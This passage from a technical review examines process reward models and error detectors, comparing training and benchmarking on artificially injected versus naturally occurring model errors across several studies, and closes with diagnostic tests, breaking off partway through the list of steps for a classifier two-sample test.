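A system has to combine the step scores before it can compare solutions. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes taking the lowest score, the last score or the average. Another common choice is to multiply the scores. If three steps score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the lowest score is 0.5, the last is 0.8, the average is 0.73 and the product is 0.36.

Best-of-N then keeps the solution with the highest combined score. The usual baseline is majority voting, which needs no checker and returns the most common final answer among the N solutions. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting returns 12, but weighted voting returns 15, by 1.7 to 0.7.

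Step checkers can also guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. In beam search, the generator proposes several next steps, the system keeps the partial solutions that the checker scores highest, and the generator extends each of those in several ways. If the checker mistakenly gives a good beginning a low score, the system may discard it, along with every solution that could have followed from it.

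### Two benchmarks with different kinds of error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by 12 language models, and experts marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. One problem was to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The model correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then used the false rule that the cosine of an angle equals the cosine of 180° minus that angle, which the experts marked as the first error.

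A checker's score on this benchmark is the harmonic mean, known as F1, of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker finds the exact first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that passes nearly everything scores badly. For example, if a is 4% and b is 95%, F1 is 7.7%.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, used artificial errors instead. They took correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions with human labels for each step, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include particular faults, such as contradictions, missing conditions and circular reasoning. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 examples and approved over 92% of the changes. (A small group of 165 examples contains no errors and tests whether checkers accept different correct solutions to the same problem.)

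The two benchmarks also differ in what they count as a fault and how they score checkers. PRMBench counts redundant steps as faults, although they do not make a solution wrong, and it scores a checker on all the steps rather than only the first error. These differences, rather than the origin of the errors, may explain why a checker does better on one benchmark than the other.

### Labels estimated from final answers

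Human labels for steps are expensive, so Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) began with a common automatic method in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each. A model then completed each solution eight times from every step. They labelled a step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. In another version, they labelled each step with the share of completions that did so.

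This method uses a generator's natural errors, so its solutions are realistic, unlike artificially corrupted ones, but some of the labels are wrong. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 20% of completions from that point succeed, all eight completions will fail 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and the method will label the step as wrong. If a step is wrong but the model recovers from the mistake in 10% of completions, at least one of the eight will succeed 57% of the time, and the method will label the step as correct.

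*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels estimated from a model's completions with the experts' labels in ProcessBench. The estimates tended to place the first error too early on problems that the model seldom solved. On problems it usually solved, misplaced errors were more often too late. Ding and colleagues therefore trained on problems that the model usually solved and softened the labels just before the estimated error. One of their checkers, trained without human step labels or a stronger model as judge, scored 59.1% on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5% for a checker that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels.

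### Why the first checkers lost to majority voting

Zhang and colleagues tested their first checkers by having them pick the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics benchmarks. Majority voting was right 66.2% of the time on average. The checker trained on yes-or-no estimated labels reached 65.5%, and the one trained on shares of successful completions reached 64.4%. A perfect checker would have reached 74.7%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right.

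Wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the checker trained on human labels scored 64.9%, which is also below majority voting. Another possible reason is that best-of-8 counts only the final answer, while a step checker is supposed to penalise faulty reasoning even when the answer is right. In ProcessBench, the experts found errors in 51.8% of the right-answer solutions to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, compared with 3.5% for school-level problems from GSM8K. A checker that correctly gives one of these solutions a low score may select a solution with a wrong answer instead.

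The rule for combining scores also mattered. Zhang and colleagues had multiplied the step scores, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. But a checker trained on estimated labels predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed, and its last score already reflects the earlier steps. Using only the last score worked much better for these checkers, so part of the poor result came from how the system used the detector.

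Zhang and colleagues then compared three sources of labels. The first two rows of the table use the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels are for PRM800K's own solutions.

| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight completions per step | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Judgments by a language model | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5% |

The three checkers rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-8 favours checkers that overlook faulty reasoning behind a right answer. This is plausible, but the three best-of-8 results are within one percentage point of each other, whereas the ProcessBench scores differ by 16. The comparison shows that a checker that is much better at finding errors may bring no gain in best-of-8, but it is weak evidence that better error-finding leads to worse choices of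 answer.

The contrast was larger between two bigger models, each with 72 billion parameters. An answer checker and a step checker were almost equally good at choosing answers, reaching 68.9% and 69.3% in best-of-8. But the step checker scored about twice as high at finding errors, with 78.3% on ProcessBench against the answer checker's 38.9%.

### The final recipe

To train that step checker, Zhang and colleagues still estimated each step's label from eight completions, but also had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judge every step. They kept only the solutions for which the two methods agreed on where the first error was, or agreed that there was none. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, the checker did about as well as one trained on all of the Qwen model's judgments, and much better than one trained on all of the labels estimated from completions. All three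 checkers had nearly the same best-of-8 results.

The final 7-billion-parameter checker, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, used more data, about 1.5 million solutions after filtering. It scored 73.5% on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, beating majority voting on all seven benchmarks. It also beat majority voting in a later comparison by Ding and colleagues on four benchmarks, by 70.1% to 68.7%. Correcting the labels clearly improved error-finding, but the gain in best-of-8 may also depend on the amount of data.

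### PathFinder-PRM and the value of natural-error benchmarks

Finding natural errors may not always be the better sign of a useful checker. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair of checkers for which ProcessBench, a test of finding natural errors, does not seem to predict the results of guided search better than PRMBench.

PathFinder-PRM, a checker developed by Pala and colleagues, reads each step twice. It first predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a wrong calculation, and whether it conflicts with the problem or earlier steps. On the second reading, it uses these two predictions to score the step as a whole. Pala and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 examples, mostly from PRM800K. They compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in a guided search that samples several next steps and continues from the highest-scoring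 one.

| | PathFinder-PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (natural errors) | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| PRMBench (artificial errors) | 67.7% | 65.5% |
| Guided search, average of six test sets | 48.3% | 46.8% |

PathFinder-PRM is worse than the other checker at finding natural errors, but better at finding artificial ones and apparently better at guiding the generator. However, this is only one pair of checkers, and a useless benchmark would predict the better of two half the time by chance. Majority voting over eight solutions scored 48.0% on the same six sets, so even the better checker barely improved on it.

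PathFinder-PRM's lead in guided search also depends on one test set, College MATH, where it scored 55.0% and the Qwen checker scored 39.0%. Without that set, the Qwen checker has the higher average, 48.3% compared with 46.9% for PathFinder-PRM. The 55.0% is higher than might be expected from ordinary sampling, where at least one of eight solutions was right on 47.5% of problems. Guided search can in principle exceed that figure, because it tries more combinations of steps.

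A difference between the tests is a more likely explanation. Pala and colleagues took the results for other checkers from an earlier paper. All five versions of PathFinder-PRM in their table scored at least 53.5% on College MATH, and none of the nine other checkers scored above 41.0%. On Olympiad Bench, every version of PathFinder-PRM scored below every other checker. Both test sets are samples of 200 problems, so the two groups of checkers may have been tested on different problems. The marking rules may also have differed.

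Comparing versions of PathFinder-PRM avoids this difficulty. Pala and colleagues report six versions, which differ in their training data or in how they divide the task. ProcessBench scores matched the order of guided search results in 13 of the 15 possible pairs, and PRMBench scores also matched in 13. For checkers of this one design, then, scores on natural and artificial errors predicted guided search results equally well.

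Both benchmarks were much worse at predicting accuracy across checkers of different designs. Song and colleagues used seven checkers to choose the best of eight solutions by a reasoning model, QwQ, and found a rank correlation of about zero (−0.05) between the checkers' PRMBench scores and their best-of-8 accuracy. For the six checkers that also have ProcessBench scores, listed by Pala and colleagues, each benchmark ranks only 8 of the 15 pairs in the same order as best-of-8 accuracy, about what guessing would give. The best-of-8 accuracies were all between 72.7% and 75.1%, so there may have been little real difference to predict.

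These results count against the idea that natural-error benchmarks always predict usefulness better, but they do not favour artificial errors either. They concern only the errors used for testing and give no evidence about training on artificial errors, because PathFinder-PRM and the Qwen checker both learned from solutions that models had written.

### Training on injected errors

A direct test would train one step checker on injected errors and an otherwise identical one on natural errors, then use each to guide the same generator. No study of step checkers appears to have run this experiment, but two come close.

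Zeng and colleagues built a checker for subjects such as law and biology. They had a small Llama model write solutions to multiple-choice questions and a larger one label the steps. By its labels, 47,163 of the 84,098 solutions contained an error. The researchers also told a language model to alter steps in the correct solutions, but adding these artificial errors to the training data did not significantly improve the checker. That data already included many natural errors, so the result does not show how well artificial errors would work alone.

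Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small language models to find and correct their own mistakes without a separate checker. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four injected errors, each followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The models were trained to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

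Wu and colleagues tested a model by giving it a solution that stopped immediately after an error and checking whether its output acknowledged the mistake. The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Recognised injected errors | Recognised natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
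| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

A coverage gap can hardly explain the multiplication results. For each of 100 natural errors, Wu and colleagues ran the injection program 10,000 times at the same point in the solution. It reproduced the exact error at least once in 99% of cases for Gemma and 95.3% for Qwen. They did not report this check for Sudoku, so missing kinds of error may account for part of the much larger drop there.

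The remaining difference is where the errors occur. The program injects errors at random points, including many where the model would have had no trouble, whereas natural errors occur where the model tends to miscalculate. The same weakness may lead it to accept the wrong result when it checks the step. Even when Qwen recognised a natural multiplication error, it often failed to repair it. It corrected 40% of natural errors, compared with 99% of injected ones. A separate checker might not share the generator's weaknesses, so its accuracy could fall less on natural errors.

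Injection training improved final accuracy on multiplication little or not at all. On Sudoku, it improved Qwen and Llama by roughly 10% but did not improve Gemma. These gains were far smaller than the recognition of injected errors would suggest.

### Predicting whether a solution will succeed

Guided search must choose which partial solution to continue, and the one with the fewest errors is not always best, because a correct beginning may lead nowhere useful and a later step may repair an error. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of checker with step labels, final-answer labels, and both. Their checker tracks the probability that a solution is on course, including the chance that a later step repairs an error.

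| Training labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-N | Beam search | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 58.3% | 72.0% | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| Final answers only | 56.2% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Both | 65.8% | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.4% |

The checker trained only on final answers was slightly worse at finding errors but almost ten points better in beam search. When the checkers supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, only the one trained on both step and answer labels beat the 63.0% reached by simply rewarding right answers. No artificial errors were involved, so a checker can be better at finding errors but worse at guiding generation even without them. However, the step labels and answer labels came from different collections, and the mixed training used three times as many examples with answer labels, so the kind of label may not explain the whole gap.

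Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, applied the same idea to diffusion models. They first tested whether finding the wrong words would be enough to correct an answer. On 77 Sudoku puzzles that LLaDA had failed to solve, they used the true solutions to blank out every wrong cell in its answers and had the model fill those cells again. This repaired only 6 puzzles. Blanking out part of the earlier reasoning as well raised the number to 13. Even a perfect word-level detector would have helped little here, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when the surrounding text stayed the same.

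Oh and colleagues' verifier, DiVR, therefore predicts whether an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. To train it, they had the generator write four solutions to each of 2,000 GSM8K training problems. They gave every partial version of a solution the same label, according to whether the final answer was right. These labels can be wrong about individual steps, but they match what DiVR has to predict.

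DiVR scores the text after each block of 32 tokens. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives for the whole block, and the system keeps the original unless one of them scores higher. This can happen up to three times per problem. With a version of LLaDA fine-tuned on GSM8K, accuracy was 68.7% for greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its top choices, and 78.8% with DiVR.

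Oh and colleagues used the same regeneration procedure with other scores to check whether the gain came only from extra attempts. Compute is the number of network runs, including those for scoring, relative to greedy decoding.

| Score that guides regeneration | GSM8K accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 68.7% | 1.0 |
| Generator's confidence | 72.2% | 2.45 |
| Generator's own yes-or-no verdict | 67.9% | 3.62 |
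| Small detector reading the generator's internal states | 74.2% | 3.07 |
| DiVR | 78.8% | 2.10 |

When DiVR compared finished right and wrong solutions to the same GSM8K problem, it ranked the right one higher 91.9% of the time. When it saw only the first block of each, it did so 70.5% of the time, which was still enough to be useful. Guided decoding corrected 154 wrong answers, and 114 of those changed course in the first block, which often determines how the model sets up the problem.

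When DiVR chose the best of four finished solutions, accuracy rose further, to 82.2%, with four times the computation of greedy decoding. Majority voting over the same solutions gave 75.7%. At least one of the four was right for 85.4% of problems, which is the highest accuracy that choosing among them could reach. DiVR came much closer to this limit than Zhang and colleagues' checkers came to theirs in best-of-8, although the generators and problems were different.

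The verifier also worked beyond its training problems. Regeneration with the same GSM8K-trained DiVR raised accuracy from 24.6% to 33.8% on the harder MATH-500 and from 35.6% to 47.2% on Countdown, which involves combining numbers to reach a target. A separate version trained on MBPP programs raised accuracy on MBPP from 24.2% to 33.6%, but solved only one more of HumanEval's 164 problems. These results show that a useful verifier can be trained on a generator's own failures. They don't show how much worse artificial errors would have been, because Oh and colleagues did not train a version on them.

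## Cases in which artificial errors helped

Oh and colleagues trained a useful verifier on a generator's own failures, but artificial errors have helped several other systems. Two train the generator directly on pairs of good and bad text, so that it learns to prefer the good text. Three train a detector, which then repairs text, selects drafts or advises human reviewers. Direct training uses no detector, so there are no detector mistakes for a search to exploit. But the gain may come from the good text in each pair rather than from the errors.

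### Code completion

Erfanian and colleagues report one of the largest gains. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small code-completion model, on 100,000 gaps from their collection and tested it on Delulu, a benchmark of 1,950 gaps built around the same four types of invented code. The original model reproduced the developer's code exactly in 42.9% of the gaps, and the fine-tuned model in 61.7%.

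But this training used only the correct fillings, so the 18.8-point gain cannot come from learning to avoid the wrong ones. Almost a third of the gain came from learning where to stop. Cutting the original model's answers to the right number of lines raised its score to 48.8%.

They also tried two methods that use both halves of each pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. ORPO combines a similar objective with ordinary training on the good answer. The table shows the share of exact matches on Delulu for two model sizes.

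| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 42.9% |
| Correct fillings only | 58.7% | 61.7% |
| Both, with ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| Both, with DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% |

With ORPO, the artificial errors added at most one point, or about 20 gaps. On eight other tests of the larger model, ORPO beat training on correct fillings three times and did worse five times. With DPO, the same pairs ruined the model. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to answers that run past the end of the gap, but cutting the answers to the right length raised the larger model's score only to 25.8%. As with Cao and Wang's summarisers, the result depended heavily on the training method.

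Comparisons between types of error need the same caution. Models trained on examples for just one type of error (invented methods, fake arguments or undefined variables) scored between 57.0% and 57.3%, which the researchers attribute to a shared lesson about not inventing names. But these models were also trained only on correct fillings, which come from the same kinds of gap for all three types, so their scores would probably be similar whatever the errors were. Training on imports alone gave 25.5%, probably because those examples move the gap to an import line and so have very different correct answers.

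Erfanian and colleagues also asked whether errors that are harder to spot are more useful. Three language models judged each wrong filling without being told that it might be wrong. The team sorted the gaps into three groups by how many judges had missed the error, then trained the model on 5,000 gaps from each group separately. The model scored 32.7% when trained on the easiest group, 37.4% when trained on the middle group and 37.7% when trained on the hardest.

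Here too, training used only the correct fillings, so the errors served to select informative gaps. All three scores are below the original model's 42.9%. A separate run on 5,000 gaps chosen without regard to difficulty scored 18.7%, lower than any of the three groups, so other factors also seem to affect results at this scale. With about 16,600 gaps per group, the differences shrank to less than one percentage point.

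The study did not include a version trained on the small model's own wrong fillings. It shows that a useful training set can be built around artificial errors, but gives little evidence that the errors themselves improved the model.

### Wrong reasoning about sounds

In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare artificial errors with a model's own. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which answers questions about sound recordings and can explain its reasoning. To make a wrong explanation, they gave a larger language model the question, a correct explanation and a detailed written description of the recording, and told it to misinterpret some detail. Another language model then continued many of these explanations with a phrase such as "Let me listen again" and corrected the mistake.

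Kim and colleagues first used ordinary fine-tuning on correct explanations, then DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the worse answer was an uncorrected wrong explanation, and the better answer was either correct from the start or began with the same mistake and then corrected it. For comparison, they repeated the DPO stage with wrong explanations sampled from Qwen2.5-Omni itself. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks of questions about audio.

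| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Correct explanations | 76.3% | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| Then DPO with the model's own errors | 77.9% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| Then DPO with artificial errors | 78.2% | 63.7% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used no wrong explanations. The second stage added between 1.0 and 1.9 points, and the source of the errors changed the result by at most 0.3 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so artificial and natural errors effectively tied. The tie is notable because artificial errors did much worse in several of the earlier comparisons.

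Kim and colleagues give two reasons for preferring artificial errors. The first is that artificial errors cover more questions. The model's own errors are available only for questions that it gets wrong while also writing out its reasoning. From 50,000 questions, one round of sampling produced about 4,100 usable examples, while the artificial method produced 31,400. A second round of sampling added 4,300, but 1,800 of these were for questions that the first round had already covered.

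The second reason concerns how likely the model was to write each explanation. Kim and colleagues report this as an average log-probability per token, which converts to the following typical probabilities:

| Explanation | Original model | After the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11% | 49% |
| Wrong, artificial | 8% | 14% |
| Wrong, the model's own | 46% | 20% |

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate its training data. It learns little from its own wrong explanations because they are already familiar, and training on them may reinforce its mistakes. Artificial explanations at least contain something new. A smaller experiment that included corrected mistakes in ordinary fine-tuning partly supports this. Artificial errors did better than the model's own by 1.7 points on MMAU and 1.9 on MMAR, but worse by 1.1 on MMSU. Leaving out the mistakes altogether worked better than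 including the artificial ones on all three benchmarks.

The likelihood argument is weaker for DPO, which teaches a model to move away from the wrong explanation. After the first stage, the artificial errors were almost as likely as the model's own, so the model might have written them itself. They were also easier than the model's own errors to tell apart from the correct explanations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference does not by itself explain the results. It could even be a disadvantage if the model already prefers the correct explanation, because the model would then have less to learn from the pair.

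DPO ruined Erfanian and colleagues' code models but not this one. Kim and colleagues started with a model already trained on correct explanations and kept the ordinary training loss alongside DPO.

The trained model sometimes corrects itself. In one example, it first identifies an amusement-park ride as a log flume, then detects metallic clanking and changes its answer to a roller coaster. Among 1,132 answers with a phrase such as "Let me listen again", 99 changed from wrong to right and 56 from right to wrong. Removing the pairs that reward correction lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on MMAR and 1.6 on MMSU, and left accuracy on MMAU almost unchanged. Training on artificial mistakes therefore seems to have helped the model correct itself, although training on its own mistakes worked about as well.

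### Input that really is corrupted

A detector trained on random words is poorly suited to catching a generator's plausible mistakes, but some systems have to work with text that already contains errors from another source. For example, an ordinary masked diffusion model that fills gaps in a faulty transcript treats every word it receives as correct. In *Trust but Verify*, Jhingran (2026) trained a small diffusion model to check whether the words around the gaps are correct.

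In half of the training texts, the words around the blanks were all correct. In most of the others, the program replaced up to 15% of those words with random words from the vocabulary. The model learned to fill the blanks and to recover the original words around them. The probability it assigns to each word it receives can then be used as a detector's score. During the first half of generation, the sampler turns up to 15% of these words back into blanks, choosing the least probable ones, and the model predicts them again.

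When 10% of the surrounding words were random, the system caught 96% of them, and 91% of the words it flagged were indeed errors. The words it put in the gaps also overlapped more with the original text. The table gives this overlap as an F1 score out of 100 for text damaged with random words and with plausible ones. Jhingran made the plausible errors by having the language model GPT-2 suggest a different word that fitted the preceding text.

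| Training | Treatment of surrounding words | F1, random errors | F1, plausible errors | Recall, plausible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps only | Left alone | 26.6 | 28.7 | – |
| Gaps only | Remasked during generation | 26.8 | 28.6 | 3.5% |
| Random errors | Repaired after the gaps are filled | 29.8 | 28.6 | 5.8% |
| Random errors | Remasked during generation | 30.4 | 29.1 | 15.0% |

These four versions separate the effect of training from that of guidance. Without the training, remasking was almost useless, because the original model gave random words a probability of about 50% simply because they were already in the text. With the training, most of the 3.8-point gain appeared even when the system left the surrounding words alone until it had filled the gaps, because the generator had become better at ignoring bad words. Acting on the detector's scores during generation added only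 about 0.7 points.

Repair did lower the perplexity of the passage as a whole, from about 59 to 14 under GPT-2 Large, close to the 13 for undamaged passages. This is partly because the measure includes the damaged words, and replacing random words with sensible ones is bound to lower it.

With plausible errors, the gain in the gaps was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The detector missed 85% of these errors, but they also did less harm, lowering the ordinary model's score by about 2.3 points, compared with 4.5 for random words. Jhingran suggests that both results arise because a word that fits its surroundings is hard to detect and does little damage to nearby predictions.

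The results come from one model with 170 million parameters and one training run per version. The test also used artificial damage, so the results might differ on real transcripts, where errors are often words that sound like the correct ones.

### An energy model that chooses drafts

In *Trajectory as the Teacher*, Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026) at Apple used artificial errors to train a detector for a generator's unfinished drafts. The generator, a relative of masked diffusion, gradually turns random words or blanks into text. The full process takes 1,024 steps, so they trained a faster "student" model to do the same in about eight.

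The training program builds several intermediate drafts to show the student where a large step should end. An earlier version of the method sampled each draft's words from the generator's probabilities without checking the result. Monsefi and colleagues instead create five candidate drafts at each point and use an energy model to select one. The program then adjusts some words to match the generator's most confident predictions. The finished student doesn't use the energy model, so the guidance adds no computation when the student writes.

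The energy model learned to rank real text, with some words still missing or random, above damaged versions of it. Just over half of the damage was random words, words of similar frequency or repeated words. Another 36% came from earlier drafts of the same text, which had fewer of the right words. Only 9% came from the generator's own attempts to reconstruct the draft.

On new texts, the detector ranked the real version above the damaged one 98.5% of the time when the process started from random words, and 99.8% when it started from blanks. But this test left out the generator's own attempts, which are the negatives most like the drafts the detector has to compare in use. The damaged versions also differed from the real ones in roughly 100 of 1,024 positions.

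Monsefi and colleagues do not report how accurately the energy model ranks candidate drafts. In the closest test, they replaced words in the student's drafts with others to which the student gave high probability. Early in training, the energy model ranked the original draft higher 67% of the time, but by the end this had fallen to 25%. Over most of the same period, its accuracy on random words stayed between 97% and 99%. The student's replacement words may have become as good as the originals or better, or the energy model may have become worse at ranking them. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but it does show that accuracy on random words is a poor guide to how the energy model ranks the student's drafts.

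More direct evidence comes from using the energy model to guide a student that had trained without it. Choosing the best of five candidates at every step lowered perplexity from 89.6 to 81.2 with eight steps, and from 75.0 to 52.0 with 64 steps. Choosing among five finished texts lowered perplexity from 89.3 to 80.4 with eight steps, but did not help with 16 steps. Using the energy model to choose between candidates can therefore help during writing, but its ranking of finished texts is much less useful than one might expect from 98.5% accuracy.

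In the main result, guided training lowered the student's perplexity from 87.6 to 56.1 with eight steps. However, the guided student started from the unguided one and then trained on another 6.4 billion tokens. The table includes a second guided student that started from the slow teacher instead. All these models begin with random words.

| Student | Training after the teacher, in billions of tokens | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
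|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 13.2 | 87.6 | 73.2 | 67.8 |
| Guided, started from the teacher | 6.4 | 79.0 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| Guided, started from the unguided student | 19.6 | 56.1 | 47.2 | 46.7 |

The guided student that started from the teacher had less training than the unguided one but still did better with 8 and 16 steps. Guidance seems to help, though the gain in this comparison is much smaller than in the headline figures. Training an unguided student on another 6.4 billion tokens would show how much of the drop to 56.1 came from guidance. The evidence is stronger for models that start from blanks, where perplexity with 8 steps fell from 516.6 to 91.4, again with less training.

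Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from repetition. When Monsefi and colleagues applied guidance from almost the beginning of generation, perplexity fell further, to 43.5, but diversity dropped to a level at which they say repetition becomes common. Their usual setting reduced diversity only slightly and raised MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, from 0.39 to 0.71 when the model continued existing texts with 16 steps.

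Guidance made little difference on mathematics problems. With eight steps per attempt, a larger guided student solved 9.2% of GSM8K problems within eight attempts, compared with 9.0% for the unguided one. Monsefi and colleagues consider this difference too small to establish a gain.

### CriticGPT

In an earlier success, people wrote the errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, an OpenAI language model that writes criticisms of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had just found it. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT through reinforcement learning to write criticisms that people would rate highly.

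When the tests used mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, people preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that people had rated as flawless, although most of those examples did not involve code.

The training may have carried over for two reasons. People, unlike a simple rule, can write bugs that depend on what a program is meant to do. The contractors also put the bugs into ChatGPT's own answers, so the surrounding code had the same style in training and in use. But the comparison with human reviewers does not isolate the effect of either factor, or show how a critic trained only on natural bugs would have done.

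CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. OpenAI intended it to help people judge a generator's outputs, and these results measure how well it does that, but not whether a generator trained on the resulting judgments would write better code.

Mohsin and colleagues later trained a test-writing model that also caught many natural errors, but its training data included its own failed repairs as well as planted bugs.

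### When artificial errors carry over

Artificial errors are most likely to help when they match the errors the system will encounter. In Jhingran's experiment, the clearest case, the same training raised the F1 score by 3.8 points on random words but brought almost no gain on plausible ones. Developers can sometimes create such a match, for instance by copying the errors of a particular text scanner, but a generator's own mistakes are harder to reproduce by rule.

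When an exact match is impossible, training on more plausible errors may help. Jhingran trained another version on a mixture of random words, common words, words close in meaning to the original and the untrained model's own guesses. None of these errors came from GPT-2, but recall on GPT-2's plausible errors rose from 15% to 35%, and precision rose from 67% to 75%. When 10% of the words were wrong, the F1 score was only 0.5 points higher than the ordinary model's, a difference that could be due to chance. When 20% were wrong, the gain was clearer, at 1.7 points.

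That mixture was both more varied and more plausible, so the experiment does not show which property mattered. There is some further support for variety in *Long Listening Thoughts*, where artificial errors covered far more questions than the model's own, and in TrueTeacher's results on XSum, but neither study varied only the range of errors. Matching plausibility is not always necessary either, since *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* found that training on random replacements partly carried over to plausible planted errors.

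Jhingran's plausible errors did little damage, but some plausible errors are serious. A wrong name or number can fit a sentence perfectly and make it false. Jhingran did not test errors of this kind, which FactCC's developers tried to imitate in summaries.

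## Tests that tell the explanations apart

When a detector does well on corruptions but guidance does little to improve generation, the cause may be distribution shift, a coverage gap, telltale traces, search pressure, or a generator or guidance method that cannot do better. Each explanation predicts different results in the nine tests below, which are ordered roughly from least to most work. Tests 1 to 4 examine the detector, and tests 5 to 9 measure the generator's output.

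### 1. Label a sample of the generator's outputs

The developer draws outputs at random, has people mark the faulty ones, and measures the detector's recall and false-alarm rate. This takes more labelling than checking only the outputs the detector flagged, but it can include errors the detector missed.

If the detector's recall on the generator's own errors is far below its recall on held-out corruptions, that suggests distribution shift, a coverage gap or telltale traces. If the two are about equal, search pressure or the generator is the more likely cause. The same labels can be used to compute the AUROC, which helps check whether the threshold is the problem.

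A small sample is often enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a share s measured on n examples, this is

standard error = √[s(1 − s) / n]

and the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 times as large. With 60 errors and a recall of 23%, the margin is about 11 points, so the true recall is probably between 12% and 34%. That is imprecise, but it rules out the 95% that the detector might have scored on corruptions. A generator that is wrong 30% of the time produces 60 errors in about 200 outputs.

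The formula is unreliable when recall is close to 0% or 100%. The detector in *HalluPeer* found all 20 genuine errors, so the formula would give a margin of error of zero. An exact calculation shows that the detector's true recall could be as low as 83%.

The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, but several errors in one text often have a common cause. On one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Sixty errors from ten texts therefore provide much less information than sixty errors from sixty texts.

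More corrupted data cannot replace these labels. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) proves that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on real data that the synthetic data does not cover. The paper demonstrates this with an image classifier deliberately built to fail, which was wrong on at most 0.5% of generated images but 99.25% of real ones. Testing it only on generated images would not have revealed the problem.

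If errors are rare, a developer can provoke more of them. Belikova and Rykov call such errors semi-natural and cite PsiloQA, a collection made by withholding information that a model needs to answer a question. The model makes these errors itself, but the mix of errors may differ from that in ordinary use, so they are better for training a detector than for estimating its recall.

### 2. Break recall down by type of error

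Suppose 12 of the 60 errors are of kinds that the corruptions include. If the detector catches 11 of those 12 and 3 of the other 48, its overall recall is 23% and the cause is a coverage gap. Distribution shift might instead lead the detector to catch 3 of the 12 and 11 of the 48, which also gives 23% recall.

Even a sample of 12 errors is large enough to distinguish 11 catches from 3, but it is too small for finer comparisons because the margin of error on the catch rate can reach 28 percentage points.

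An easy check is to plant the usual corruptions in generator outputs that people have marked as sound. If the detector still catches them, it works on text in the generator's style, so the generator's own errors must differ from the planted ones in some way other than style. If it misses them, distribution shift is at least part of the problem.

The developer can also measure coverage directly, as Wu and colleagues did for multiplication. For 70% of the errors they examined from Qwen2.5, their injection program produced exactly the same wrong step as the model more than 15% of the time. When coverage is this good and recall is still poor, adding more kinds of corruption is unlikely to help much.

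### 3. Train a classifier to tell corruptions from real errors

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could come from the same source. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe how to do this with an ordinary classifier:

1. Take equal numbers of examples from the two sets, here corrupted texts and the generator's faulty outputs, and label each by its set.
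2. Shuffle them and put some aside for testing.
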